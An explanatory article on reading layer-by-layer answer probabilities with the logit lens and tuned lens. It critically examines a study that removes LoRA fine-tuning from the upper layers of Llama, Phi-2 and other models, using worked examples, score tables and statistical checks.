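# Which Layers of a Fine-Tuned Language Model Carry Task Adaptation? Evidence from Layer-by-Layer Answer Probabilities

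## What does it mean to read an answer's probability from a middle layer?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next in a text. Developers first train the model on a huge, general body of text. They, or the people who use the model, often then train it on something narrower, such as summarising chats or answering questions from documents, which is called fine-tuning. The network is a stack of layers of the same design, from a dozen in small models to a hundred or more in the largest, and fine-tuning may change every layer. Finding out which layers carry the new ability would help explain how these models work. It would also have a practical use, because people could avoid storing or running changes that the ability doesn't depend on.

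One way to look for the layers that carry task adaptation is to estimate, after each layer, the probability the model would give the correct answer if it stopped there. This takes little compute. In fine-tuned models, the probability often stays near zero through the lower layers and then climbs steeply. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All LoRA Parameters Are Essential*, treat the start of the climb as a "boundary layer". They attribute understanding the input to the layers below it and shaping the answer to the layers above it, and they remove the fine-tuning from the layers above. Whether the curve supports this interpretation depends on what the estimated probability measures.

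### One prompt, from bottom to top

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tests models on short family stories. In one, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the correct next word is "daughter".

The model first cuts this text into units called tokens. A common short word is usually one token, while a rarer one may take several. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for looking inside language models, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same throughout the model (1,600 in the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model). From there, each token position has one running vector,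 which the layers change only by adding to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position a hidden state.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions. In the "decoder-only" design of today's chat models, a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions but never on later ones. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step from layer l−1 to layer l in two lines, leaving out the normalisation inside the layer:

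h'_l = h_(l−1) + Attention_l(h_(l−1))

h_l = h'_l + FeedForward_l(h'_l)

Here h_0 stands for the initial token vectors. Repeated substitution shows that h_l equals h_0 plus everything that the attention and feed-forward parts of layers 1 to l have added. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

In the family story, the facts about John and Elizabeth have to reach the last position, at the end of "Michael's", because the prediction of the next token comes from there. After the last layer, L, three operations remain. The final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. The unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2), multiplies the vector and yields one score per token, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that are positive and sum to one, by p_i = e^(z_i)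 / Σ_j e^(z_j). In one line:

p = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_L))

Each run of the model produces one new token. To generate more text, the software appends that token to the input and runs the model again.

### The logit lens

Every hidden state has the same length as the last one, so nothing stops anyone from applying the final normalisation and the unembedding earlier. That is the whole of the technique called the logit lens:

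p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

At the top layer, the formula gives the model's real output, which provides a way to check the calculation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, confirms the match for every prompt. At lower layers, the formula gives a probability that the model never computes in normal use. Curth and colleagues point out that reading layer l this way assumes that all the layers above l add exactly nothing. A ground-truth probability of 0.02 at layer 15 is therefore the probability that a hypothetical model, made of only the first 15 layers and the output machinery, would assign to the correct answer. The full model may still be almost certain to produce that answer.

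Barez and colleagues credit the idea to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who tried it on GPT-2 in 2020. Much of the later vocabulary goes back to what the lens showed there. In the lowest layers, the top-ranked token was sometimes nonsense, and the readouts almost never resembled the input token, even right after the first layer. By somewhere in the middle, the distribution was often close to the final one, and the remaining layers adjusted it. After "an aut" in a sentence about GPT-3, for example, a middle layer favoured "oreceptor" before the upper layers arrived at the correct "oregressive". In a text that repeated a phrase about plasma nearly word for word, "plasma" became the top-ranked token only in the last few layers, although the model only had to copy it. Even in this first trial, the depth at which an answer appeared varied a good deal from one sentence to the next.

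The flat stretch and the climb are sharper in newer models. In the 28-layer model of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability of the target word stays near zero through layers 0 to 21 and rises sharply between layers 22 and 27. Curth and colleagues followed the total probability of 14 family words ("daughter", "uncle" and so on) in five families of models with up to 14 billion parameters. In all of them, it became very high from around two thirds of the way up the layers, although none had been fine-tuned on the family stories. Since a steep rise in the upper layers can occur without any training on the task, finding one in a fine-tuned model is not by itself evidence that fine-tuning caused it.

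The lens also introduces errors, because W_U is suited to the last layer's hidden states and lower layers may represent the same information differently. A variant called the tuned lens adds a learned linear correction for each layer.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and suppose the logit lens gave these readouts for the story about Elizabeth at a middle layer and at a later one:

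| Token | Logit, middle layer | Probability | Logit, later layer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| daughter (correct) | 1.0 | 0.32 | 4 | 0.94 |
| sister | 1.2 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.05 |
| son | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.02 |

The ground-truth probability is the probability that the readout gives to the token of the reference answer, here "daughter". It rises from 0.32 at the middle layer to 0.94 at the later layer. The maximum probability is the highest probability that the readout gives to any token, and it rises from 0.39 to 0.94. At the middle layer a wrong word has the highest probability, but at the later layer "daughter" does.

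A rise in maximum probability means that the readout has become more peaked, which would also happen if the model were settling on a wrong answer such as "sister". A rise in ground-truth probability means that the right answer has become more probable, but this measure requires a reference answer and doesn't count good answers that are worded differently. Chen and colleagues propose finding the boundary from the average ground-truth probability, though several of their graphs plot the average maximum probability.

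A third measure is whether the correct token ranks first. Curth and colleagues use two versions, one that ranks the whole vocabulary and one that ranks only the 14 family words. This measure is coarser. If the middle-layer logit of "daughter" rises from 1.0 to 1.3, its probability rises only from 0.32 to 0.39, but the answer goes from being counted as wrong to being counted as right.

In the toy case, which has three tokens, a readout that favours none of them gives each a probability of one third. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it gives each about 0.00002, which looks like zero on an ordinary graph. A token whose line is flat along the bottom may therefore already rank well above most others. Unlike the toy case, published curves are also usually averages over many examples (Chen and colleagues sample 100 per dataset). An average of 0.47 could come from 100 answers that each have a probability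 near 0.47, or from 50 at 0.94 and 50 still near zero.

### Answers longer than one token

Curth and colleagues chose their family words so that every answer is a single token. Most tasks are not so obliging. *Semantic Gravity Wells* lets the first token stand for the whole target, and the usual alternative is teacher forcing. The experimenter feeds in the question together with the complete reference answer, in a single run. Because no position can draw on later ones, the prediction for each answer token rests on the question and on the correct tokens before it, whatever the model would have written by itself. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes this as the implicit standard in training transformer language models, and it is how fine-tuning normally works too. The probability of an answer y to a question q is then a product over its tokens, or in logarithms a sum:

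log P(y | q) = Σ_t log P(y_t | q, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The logit lens reads a middle layer's hidden state at the position just before each answer token, so a four-token answer has four probability curves.

The result depends on how the token probabilities are combined. Suppose the readout gives the first token of a three-token answer a probability of only 0.32 and the other two 0.95 each. The product is 0.29 and the average is 0.74. In work on models that answer questions about video, *Frames2LoRA* (2026) averages the log probabilities, which in this example corresponds to a probability of 0.66.

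The later tokens of an answer are often easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, point out that once a model has received "Massachusetts", it will tend to continue with "Institute of Technology" no matter whose employer the question was about. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 factual questions, and for two thirds of them the model's own free answer disagreed with the reference. On those questions, it still ranked the correct token first 37.6% of the time under teacher forcing, compared with 40.6% on the questions where its answer agreed. A high probability on an answer's third or fourth token is weak evidence that a layer's hidden state contains the answer, since much of that probability may come from fluency alone.

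### Fine-tuning with LoRA, and how to switch it off

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, and leaves behind a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which has since become one of the standard ways to fine-tune. Take one weight matrix W of the base model, meaning the model as it was before the fine-tuning under study. (It may well be a finished chat model that has gone through earlier rounds.) LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input x yields

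y = Wx + BAx

up to a constant factor that one can fold into B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting of Chen and colleagues, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, which makes 65,536 numbers for the pair. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. The product is then zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model, so whatever fine-tuning does to this matrix ends up in BA.

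For deployment, users commonly merge the product BA into the frozen weights W, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers W, so one base model can serve many tasks in turn.

The same property makes LoRA convenient for experiments on depth. Each layer l has its own pairs of matrices, and one can put a switch g_l in front of them:

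W_l + g_l · B_l A_l, with g_l equal to 1 or 0

Setting the switch to 0 in every layer above the twentieth produces, without new training, a model with fine-tuned weights in layers 1 to 20 and base weights in the rest. The upper layers still run, only without their fine-tuning, so this is a much milder change than skipping them.

Still, the result is a model that training never produced. Training adjusted the matrices of all the layers together, but after the switch the upper layers use base weights that were never trained on the hidden states coming from the fine-tuned lower layers. If the score holds up, the removed part wasn't needed for that test, but a drop may mean either that the model lost something the task requires or only that the two halves are mismatched.

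### Readable, changed, needed

A curve of ground-truth probabilities shows the layer at which the answer becomes readable through the unembedding. It doesn't show where fine-tuning changed the model, which requires comparing weights, for instance the size of B_l A_l in each layer. To find out which of those changes are necessary for the behaviour, one has to remove or restore them and run the task. The argument for a boundary layer infers which changes are necessary from a probability curve, although Chen and colleagues also test the removal directly.

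The information that can be read from a hidden state can differ from the information the model uses. Lincroft and colleagues show this with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the hidden state from another. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the state at "Tower" in layer 20. Patching that state into a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a much larger difference in how a model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. A probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, detected the attribute most easily at layer 8, but altering the hidden states there had no effect on the output. Interventions began to work only near layer 36. In small two-layer models trained on brackets, *Dissociating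 Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found quantities that a probe could read but whose removal made almost no difference.

The size of a layer's update is also a poor guide to whether the update is needed. *Frames2LoRA* switched off the LoRA matrices of a 24-layer model one layer at a time and rescored the reference text. Removing large updates from some lower layers barely changed the score, while removing the updates from several upper layers hurt it more. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the upper layers are dispensable. Neighbouring layers can compensate when one layer's update is removed, which hides its contribution, and the score was a probability at the output, which upper layers influence most directly.

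The location of the changes may even be largely arbitrary. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) froze LoRA's A matrices and trained only 50,000 randomly chosen entries of the B matrices, spread across all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 61.6%, compared with 62.4% for full LoRA. If randomly chosen entries work nearly as well, a map of the changed weights is weak evidence of where the task required changes. The choice of entries did matter in reinforcement learning. On grade-school mathematics, training 10,000 random entries raised the same model's score only from 9.5% to 9.8%, while training 10,000 entries chosen by their gradients raised it to 64.2%.

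Which layers need the adapter also depends on the behaviour being measured. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tested an adapter for a text-based household game by keeping it in only one band of a 28-layer model at a time. The model won 90% of 60 games with the whole adapter, 83% with only the middle band (layers 9 to 18), and about half with only the lower band (48%) or only the upper band. On a second score, labelled rule A, the whole adapter again reached 90%, but the middle band reached only 52%, the upper band 48%, and the lower band zero.

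## What did the boundary-layer experiment measure and find?

Chen and colleagues published two kinds of evidence for a boundary layer in March 2025. They plotted layer-by-layer probabilities for fine-tuned models, and they measured the same models' scores after removing LoRA from the upper layers. The scores are the better evidence, and they have little to do with the curves because the procedure that normally chose the boundary doesn't use a curve.

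### Three models and four tasks

The experiment used Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, and two chat models from Meta, Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one task at a time, with LoRA matrices of rank 8 and three passes over the training data.

The first task was answering questions from *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One asks for the former band of the member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. Answering it takes one article to identify him as Andrew Wood and another to find that Wood had been the singer of Malfunkshun. The second task was arithmetic, using the GSM8K problems from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Human writers composed these grade-school problems, which take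 two to eight steps to solve. The remaining tasks were summarising short chats (SAMSum) and translating English news into Chinese (WMT23).

Each task has its own scores. For HotpotQA, exact match is the percentage of answers that count as correct, and F1 measures how many words the output shares with the reference answer, falling when the output contains extra words. GSM8K answers are scored only on the final number. ROUGE-L scores a summary by the longest sequence of words, gaps allowed, that it shares with the reference. BLEU scores a translation by how many of its short word sequences also occur in the reference. Because a good summary may share few words with the reference, Chen and colleagues also had three commercial language models rate each summary from 0 to 10. They call the average, expressed as a percentage, the GPT-Score.

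### Two ways to choose the boundary

For the simpler method, Chen and colleagues took 100 test examples per dataset and averaged each layer's probabilities at the first four tokens of the answer. Someone applying the method finds the layer where this average begins to rise and switches off LoRA above it. In their exploratory runs, Chen and colleagues kept LoRA only in the bottom 10, 20 or 25 layers.

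The usefulness of such a curve depends on the task. Four tokens may cover a whole HotpotQA answer, but they cover only the opening of a written GSM8K solution. For example, the reference solution to a problem about sharing cookies begins "Beth bakes 4" and gives the final answer, 6, three lines later. Models depend on this written working. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer straight away, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. A GSM8K curve over the first four tokens therefore shows where the model becomes confident about how to start a sentence, which is almost unrelated to whether it can solve the problem.

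The main curves are also labeled as maximum probability, which can rise even when the most likely token is wrong, and the softmax function makes any rise look steeper. These graphs can show that fine-tuned models become confident in their upper layers, but not that the lower layers already contain the right content.

Chen and colleagues describe their other method as more precise. It is a search. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and so 32 candidate boundaries. For each candidate k, the software leaves LoRA on in layers 1 to k, switches it off above, generates answers to 500 validation examples (examples set aside for making such choices) and scores them. The best candidate becomes the boundary:

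k* = argmax_k S(k)

where S(k) is the validation score with LoRA active only in layers 1 to k. That makes 16,000 generated answers for each task, after which the model runs on the test set with the winning boundary.

The search doesn't use probabilities from the middle layers, so it would return a boundary even if the curve were flat. A good test score after the search is evidence that the model can do without LoRA above layer k*, but not that the answer becomes readable at k*. Linking the two would require showing that k* matches the layer indicated by the curve, preferably on tasks whose curves start to climb at clearly different depths.

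The best boundary seems to depend little on the task. When Chen and colleagues varied it between layers 10 and 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, boundaries of about 15 to 20 scored best on all four tasks. They suggest 15 or 20 as a default for anyone who wants to skip the search. The search couldn't locate the boundary much more precisely. With 500 examples and an accuracy around 73%, a single validation score has a standard error of 2 points, so the ranking of neighbouring candidates is partly due to chance.

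### Scores with and without the upper LoRA matrices

Chen and colleagues report three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The first has LoRA in all layers. The second was trained without LoRA above layer 20. The third uses their own method, which trains LoRA in all layers and then removes it above the boundary.

| Task and score | LoRA in all layers | LoRA trained only in layers 1–20 | LoRA trained in all layers, then removed above the boundary |
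|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact match | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K, exact match | 73.1 | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-L | 38.2 | 37.7 | 38.1 |
| SAMSum, GPT-Score | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| Translation, BLEU | 33.0 | 33.3 | 35.8 |

Removing the upper matrices from Llama-3.1-8B lowers F1 and ROUGE-L by a tenth of a point and raises the other scores. By these measures, the model doesn't need the fine-tuning above the boundary for these tasks. This part of the claim rests on a direct intervention, so it doesn't depend on the curves.

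The older models' results are less uniform. On GSM8K, Llama2-7B rises from 36.1 to 38.6 and Phi-2 from 57.1 to 57.8. Phi-2 also gains almost 3 points in exact match on HotpotQA, but its ROUGE-L drops from 33.7 to 32.5, and Llama2-7B loses nearly 2 points of F1. In translation, Llama2-7B rises from 27.0 to 27.4 BLEU, while Phi-2 falls from 6.4 to 5.4.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to Phi-2's weakness. They suggest that a model that has barely learned to translate may need all of its LoRA matrices to make up for what it doesn't know. A BLEU score of 6.4 is indeed very poor. But the search should have guarded against this loss, because the candidate boundaries presumably include the top layer, which keeps LoRA everywhere. Either the boundary that scored best on the 500 validation sentences was a bad choice for the 2,074 test sentences, or the method removed something from Phi-2 regardless.

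### How much is a gain of one point worth?

Chen and colleagues also claim that removal makes the models better, which is harder to establish. The gain of 1.2 points on GSM8K amounts to about 16 of the 1,319 test problems. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n problems is √(p(1−p)/n), which here is √(0.731 × 0.269 / 1,319), or 1.2 points. The gain is therefore no larger than the standard error of one of the two scores. A paired comparison would be more precise, since both versions of the model face the same problems. If removal changed whether the answer was correct on one problem in ten, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points, and a gain of 1.2 could still easily be due to chance. HotpotQA has 7,405 test questions and a standard error of about 0.5 points, so sampling error is a less likely explanation for the gain of 1.0 there.

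The GSM8K result does recur, which counts in its favour. Chen and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.1-8B experiment at LoRA ranks 16 and 32. Together with the three models at rank 8, this makes five comparisons on GSM8K, and removal scores higher in all of them, by between 0.2 and 2.5 points.

The choice of boundary may have contributed to these gains. The *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 training problems, 1,319 test problems and no validation set. Chen and colleagues list 7,473 training, 1,319 validation and 1,319 test problems. Their validation problems can't have been held out from the training set, because all 7,473 training problems are still listed as such, and there are exactly as many validation problems as test problems. If they are the test problems, then up to 500 of the problems used to measure the gain had already been used to choose the boundary. And if the candidates include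 the top layer, the chosen boundary can never score below the full adapter on the examples used to select it, so we would expect small, consistent gains. Alternatively, Chen and colleagues may have put the boundary at layer 15, as they did for datasets without a validation set, in which case the test problems didn't influence the choice. Their description doesn't make clear which method they used.

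Chen and colleagues also report validation and test sets of the same size for HotpotQA, with 7,405 questions each. This isn't suspicious by itself, because Yang and colleagues created one development set and two separate test sets for HotpotQA, all with 7,405 questions. Chen and colleagues don't specify which of these they used.

Translation offers the firmest improvement. The validation and test sets differ in size (500 and 2,074 sentences), and Llama-3.1-8B's gain is large at every rank:

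| LoRA rank | GSM8K, all layers | GSM8K, upper LoRA removed | BLEU, all layers | BLEU, upper LoRA removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 33.0 | 35.8 |
| 16 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 32.9 | 36.8 |
| 32 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 32.6 | 36.0 |

The gain also appeared on other kinds of text. Chen and colleagues took the model they had trained on news, kept the same boundary, and tested it on 2,000 sentences from each of two other sources. Removing the upper LoRA matrices raised BLEU from 19.9 to 21.0 on general text and from 22.6 to 24.9 on biomedical text. Llama-3.1-8B therefore seems to translate better without them. Of the other two models, one gained 0.4 and the other lost 1.0, so there is no reason to expect an improvement in general.

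### Longer outputs and a lenient score

Removing the upper matrices changes how the models write. Chen and colleagues show this most clearly with an additional task, in which Llama-3.1-8B judged whether a reply fits a dialogue from an online shop. After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, the model should always output the single word "Yes" or "No". Without the upper LoRA matrices, 13% of the outputs went on to explain the verdict. Accuracy rose from 68.6% to 69.8%, a difference of 24 out of 2,000 dialogues, which is again about one standard error.

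Longer outputs matter a great deal for the HotpotQA result, because its two scores move in opposite directions. Exact match rises and F1 falls. Under the usual definition this would be odd for a model that has become wordier. In *hotpot evaluate v1*, a script for scoring HotpotQA, an output is an exact match only if it equals the reference once both have gone through the same normalisation. Suppose the reference is "Malfunkshun" and the model writes "His former band was Malfunkshun". The output isn't an exact match. One of its five words is right, so precision is 0.2, recall is 1, and F1 is

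2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33

The wordy answer lowers both scores. If the scorer instead accepts any output that contains the reference, the same answer gets full marks for exact match but still only 0.33 for F1. The results show this pattern, with exact match higher than F1.

Chen and colleagues' wording suggests that they used the lenient version. They say the HotpotQA scores measure how completely an output contains the label, and they read the higher exact match as a sign that more outputs contain the correct answer. Their error analysis is stronger evidence. It covers only questions where removal lowered F1, yet it includes cases in which both versions of the model answered correctly. Under the usual definition of exact match, both outputs would have an F1 of 1, so removal could not have lowered it. "Correct" must therefore have a looser meaning there. In 96% of these cases, the output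 after removal contained the whole original output plus more text.

Containing the answer is a reasonable thing to measure, and a reader who gets "Malfunkshun" inside a sentence has got the answer. But a lenient score has a built-in preference for longer outputs, which have more chances to include the right words. A gain of 1.0 point from a model that has started to write more is weak evidence that it understands the articles better. The translation result doesn't share this weakness, because extra words lower BLEU. (They could raise it only if the earlier translations had been too short, which BLEU also penalises.)

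A further HotpotQA result probably has its labels the wrong way round. Chen and colleagues divide the questions into "bridge" questions, like the one about Malfunkshun, and "comparison" questions, which ask for a yes or no or for a choice between two things. They report that exact match rose from 78.1 to 79.7 on bridge questions and from 71.9 to 72.7 on comparison questions. The overall score has to be a weighted average of the two. If w is the share of bridge questions, then

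73.1 = 78.1w + 71.9(1 − w)

which gives w = 0.19, and the scores after removal give 0.20. The same calculation on the baseline results of Yang and colleagues gives a share of 80% for bridge questions in the development set. Most likely the two rows have changed places, and the larger gain belongs to the comparison questions. That would undercut Chen and colleagues' view that removal helps most where the form of the answer is least constrained.

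The F1 scores are also inconsistent with the main results. Weighting the two groups 20 to 80 gives an F1 of 80.2 before removal and 79.0 after, whereas the main results show a fall from 80.4 to 80.3.

Three computer science students compared 30 pairs of outputs per task on fluency, accuracy, readability and completeness. They preferred the longer summaries from the version without upper LoRA in 90% of comparisons, but preferred its translations in only 56.7%, which is close to chance for 30 examples. Language models used as judges preferred its summaries 62.4% of the time and its translations 55.8% of the time.

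Longer summaries tend to be more complete, but the added text can contain mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' example, two friends discuss a stand-up routine. The original summary includes only that they enjoy watching it. The summary after removal correctly adds that they will look for more videos on YouTube. It also adds that the comedian is Russian, which nobody in the chat mentions. One friend remarks only that the routine shows how Americans see Russians.

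### Less overfitting, or less fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues offer two compatible explanations for the gains. First, they argue that the upper LoRA matrices mostly teach the model to imitate the form of the training answers, which restricts its reasoning. In their view, removing these matrices lets the model answer more freely while still using what the lower matrices have learned. Second, they argue that the upper matrices overfit, adapting to accidents of the training data, and that removing them undoes some of the damage.

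The evidence for freer generation is good, if "freer" means longer and less like the training answers. The explanations after "Yes" and "No", the drop in F1 and the readers' preference for the new summaries are all consistent with this. It is a much bigger claim that this freedom improves reasoning. Only GSM8K, of the four tasks, tests step-by-step reasoning directly, and its gains are the ones that sampling error and the choice of boundary could explain.

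Chen and colleagues base the overfitting explanation on their experiments with higher ranks, where the adapter has more capacity to memorise. They see signs of overfitting on both GSM8K and translation. In translation, the model with LoRA in all layers does get slightly worse as the rank grows, from 33.0 to 32.6 BLEU. On GSM8K, however, it improves from 73.1 to 75.8, while the benefit of removal shrinks to 0.2 points at rank 32. If removal worked by reducing overfitting, it should help more at the highest rank. An adapter that had learned patterns specific to news should also do the most harm on other kinds of text, yet removal added 2.8 BLEU on news, 1.1 on general text and 2.3 on biomedical text. Differences in BLEU are hard to compare across datasets, so this last result is only weak evidence against the overfitting explanation.

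A simpler explanation would also account for much of this result. All three models could already follow written instructions to some degree before this fine-tuning, and the main results omit the base models' scores. If fine-tuning made a base model worse at something, removing any sizeable part of the fine-tuning could recover some of the lost performance, regardless of which layers were involved. One useful comparison would be to multiply every layer's LoRA update by, say, 0.6. If the scores rose by as much, the gain would depend on the strength of the fine-tuning rather than the boundary. Another test would be to remove LoRA from an equal number of lower layers, which belongs with a wider set of experiments that combine layers from two versions of a model.

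One further analysis appears to support the division into lower and upper layers. This time Chen and colleagues used the ground-truth probability, computing it for the first answer token at every layer, with and without the upper LoRA matrices, and plotting the difference. On HotpotQA and SAMSum, removing these matrices made the correct token more probable, especially near the output. On GSM8K the difference stayed flat, which they attribute to the reasoning that has to come before the answer.

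The rise near the output means that the reference answer's first token became more likely even as the outputs grew longer, so the extra words probably tend to follow the answer instead of delaying it. In the lower layers, the difference must be exactly zero whatever those layers do, because the two versions have identical weights up to the boundary and receive the same prompt, which makes their hidden states identical there.

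### Which layers learn the format?

Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about which layers handle formatting. In discussing the main results, they say the model learns to format its answers through the lower LoRA matrices. Elsewhere, including in their analysis of the longer outputs, they credit the upper ones. They probably meant the upper matrices in both cases, because the first passage goes on to describe the effect of dropping these matrices, and the method drops only upper ones.

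The model trained without LoRA above layer 20 still learned the task and nearly all of the expected answer form. It lost half a point on both F1 and ROUGE-L, and its exact match on HotpotQA was almost the same as that of the model with LoRA in every layer (73.0 against 73.1). This model is the best test of whether the lower layers can learn form as well as content, because if they could learn only content, it should have answered in the base model's wordier style and lost more on F1 and ROUGE-L.

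Chen and colleagues take this run as proof that both of their steps are necessary, because training an adapter in all layers and then removing its upper part did better, most visibly in translation (35.8 BLEU against 33.3). The comparison does show that an adapter's lower part learns something different when the layers above it are also trainable. Perhaps the upper matrices do some of the learning to imitate the reference answers, so the lower ones learn less of it, and removing the upper ones leaves a more lightly adapted model. If so, the upper layers learn formatting when LoRA is available there, and the lower layers learn it otherwise. The upper layers' role would then depend on how Chen and colleagues trained the model rather than being fixed by depth.

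## How much of the sharp rise is produced by the readout itself?

Chen and colleagues saw evidence of a boundary layer in plots of probabilities, but softmax can turn a steady rise in logits into a jump in probability. A toy calculation shows how strong this effect is.

### Steady growth, steep curve

Take a model with 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the size used in Llama 3. Suppose that every layer raises the correct token's logit by 0.5 relative to the other N = 128,255 tokens, which all tie. After layer l, the correct token leads by d = 0.5l. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change a softmax, so the other logits can all be set to 0. Each of them then adds e^0 = 1 to the sum, which gives

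p_l = e^d / (e^d + N) = 1 / (1 + e^(ln N − d))

The probability reaches one half where d = ln N = 11.76, between layers 23 and 24. The table compares the probability with two other measures. Rank is the correct token's position in the readout. KL divergence measures how far the readout p_l is from the model's final output p_L. It is the sum of p_L(t) · ln(p_L(t) / p_l(t)) over all tokens t, and is zero when the two agree.

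| Layer | Logit lead | Probability | Rank | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00001 | tied | 11.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.0004 | 1 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.02 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 28 | 14 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The probability stays near zero for the first half of the layers and then climbs from 10% to 90% in about nine layers, even though no layer in this model does anything special. The rank reaches its final value at layer 1. The KL divergence falls by about half a nat per layer through the lower layers, where the probability looks flat, and levels off where the probability climbs.

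We can also predict where the climb occurs. For the final probability to be 0.99, the lead has to reach ln N + ln 99, or 16.4. If the lead grows evenly, it passes ln N, or 11.76, after 72% of the layers, whether the model has 12 layers or 100. With GPT-2's smaller vocabulary, the figure is 70%. A rise that starts around two thirds of the way through the layers is roughly what we would expect from a model whose layers have no specialized roles.

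The same distortion affects comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Suppose the base model's lead grows by 0.3 per layer, and fine-tuning increases this to 0.5 in every layer, which raises the final probability from 0.10 to 0.99. Layers 1 to 16 supply half of the additional lead, but the two probability curves differ by only 0.02 after layer 16 and by 0.55 after layer 24. The adaptation therefore appears to occur mostly in the upper layers, even though every layer contributed equally.

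### Is the growth really steady?

In real models, the other tokens never tie, and a few strong competitors can matter more than the size of the vocabulary. Layers also don't simply build on each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports that in five of seven major families of open models, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream.

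To find out whether the lead itself grows late, one needs a measure that the softmax doesn't bend. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use the log-odds between two possible answers. If z is the normalised hidden state and u_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, then

log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false)

The softmax denominator is the same for both tokens, so it cancels and the log-odds are linear in z. Chlenski and colleagues applied this measure at every layer of five instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 true-or-false questions about short passages. Questions whose answer is "true" separated from those whose answer is "false" almost entirely in the upper half of the layers. So on this task, the late rise is present even without the softmax, which exaggerates it.

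In the same study, Chlenski and colleagues also deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how the hidden state changed. The change appeared within roughly the first tenth of the layers and then stayed about the same size. Its component along the direction that separates "true" from "false" was small throughout the lower half and grew tenfold to a hundredfold over the last 30% of the layers. The passage therefore changes the hidden state in the lower layers along directions that this readout doesn't measure. This doesn't show that the lower layers contain the answer, since deleting an irrelevant sentence also changes the hidden state.

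### Why a lower layer can look empty

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give two reasons why the logit lens can miss information in the lower layers. First, the upper layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, and the unembedding may rely on it as a constant. The logit lens leaves this vector out, so the unembedding receives an input unlike any it gets in normal use. Second, the same information may lie along different directions at different depths. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of hidden states differ more between layers that are farther apart.

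The logit lens's errors can be large. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no plausible predictions below layer 21. It also favoured some tokens over others regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias as the KL divergence between the average readout and the average final output, and found 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times larger, differ by 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers, which nostalgebraist had almost never seen in GPT-2. A flat stretch in a probability curve may therefore mean that the answer isn't present yet, or that it is present in a form the unembedding doesn't pick up.

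### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed to translate each layer's hidden states before decoding them. For every layer l, their tuned lens has a square matrix A_l and a vector b_l:

q_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

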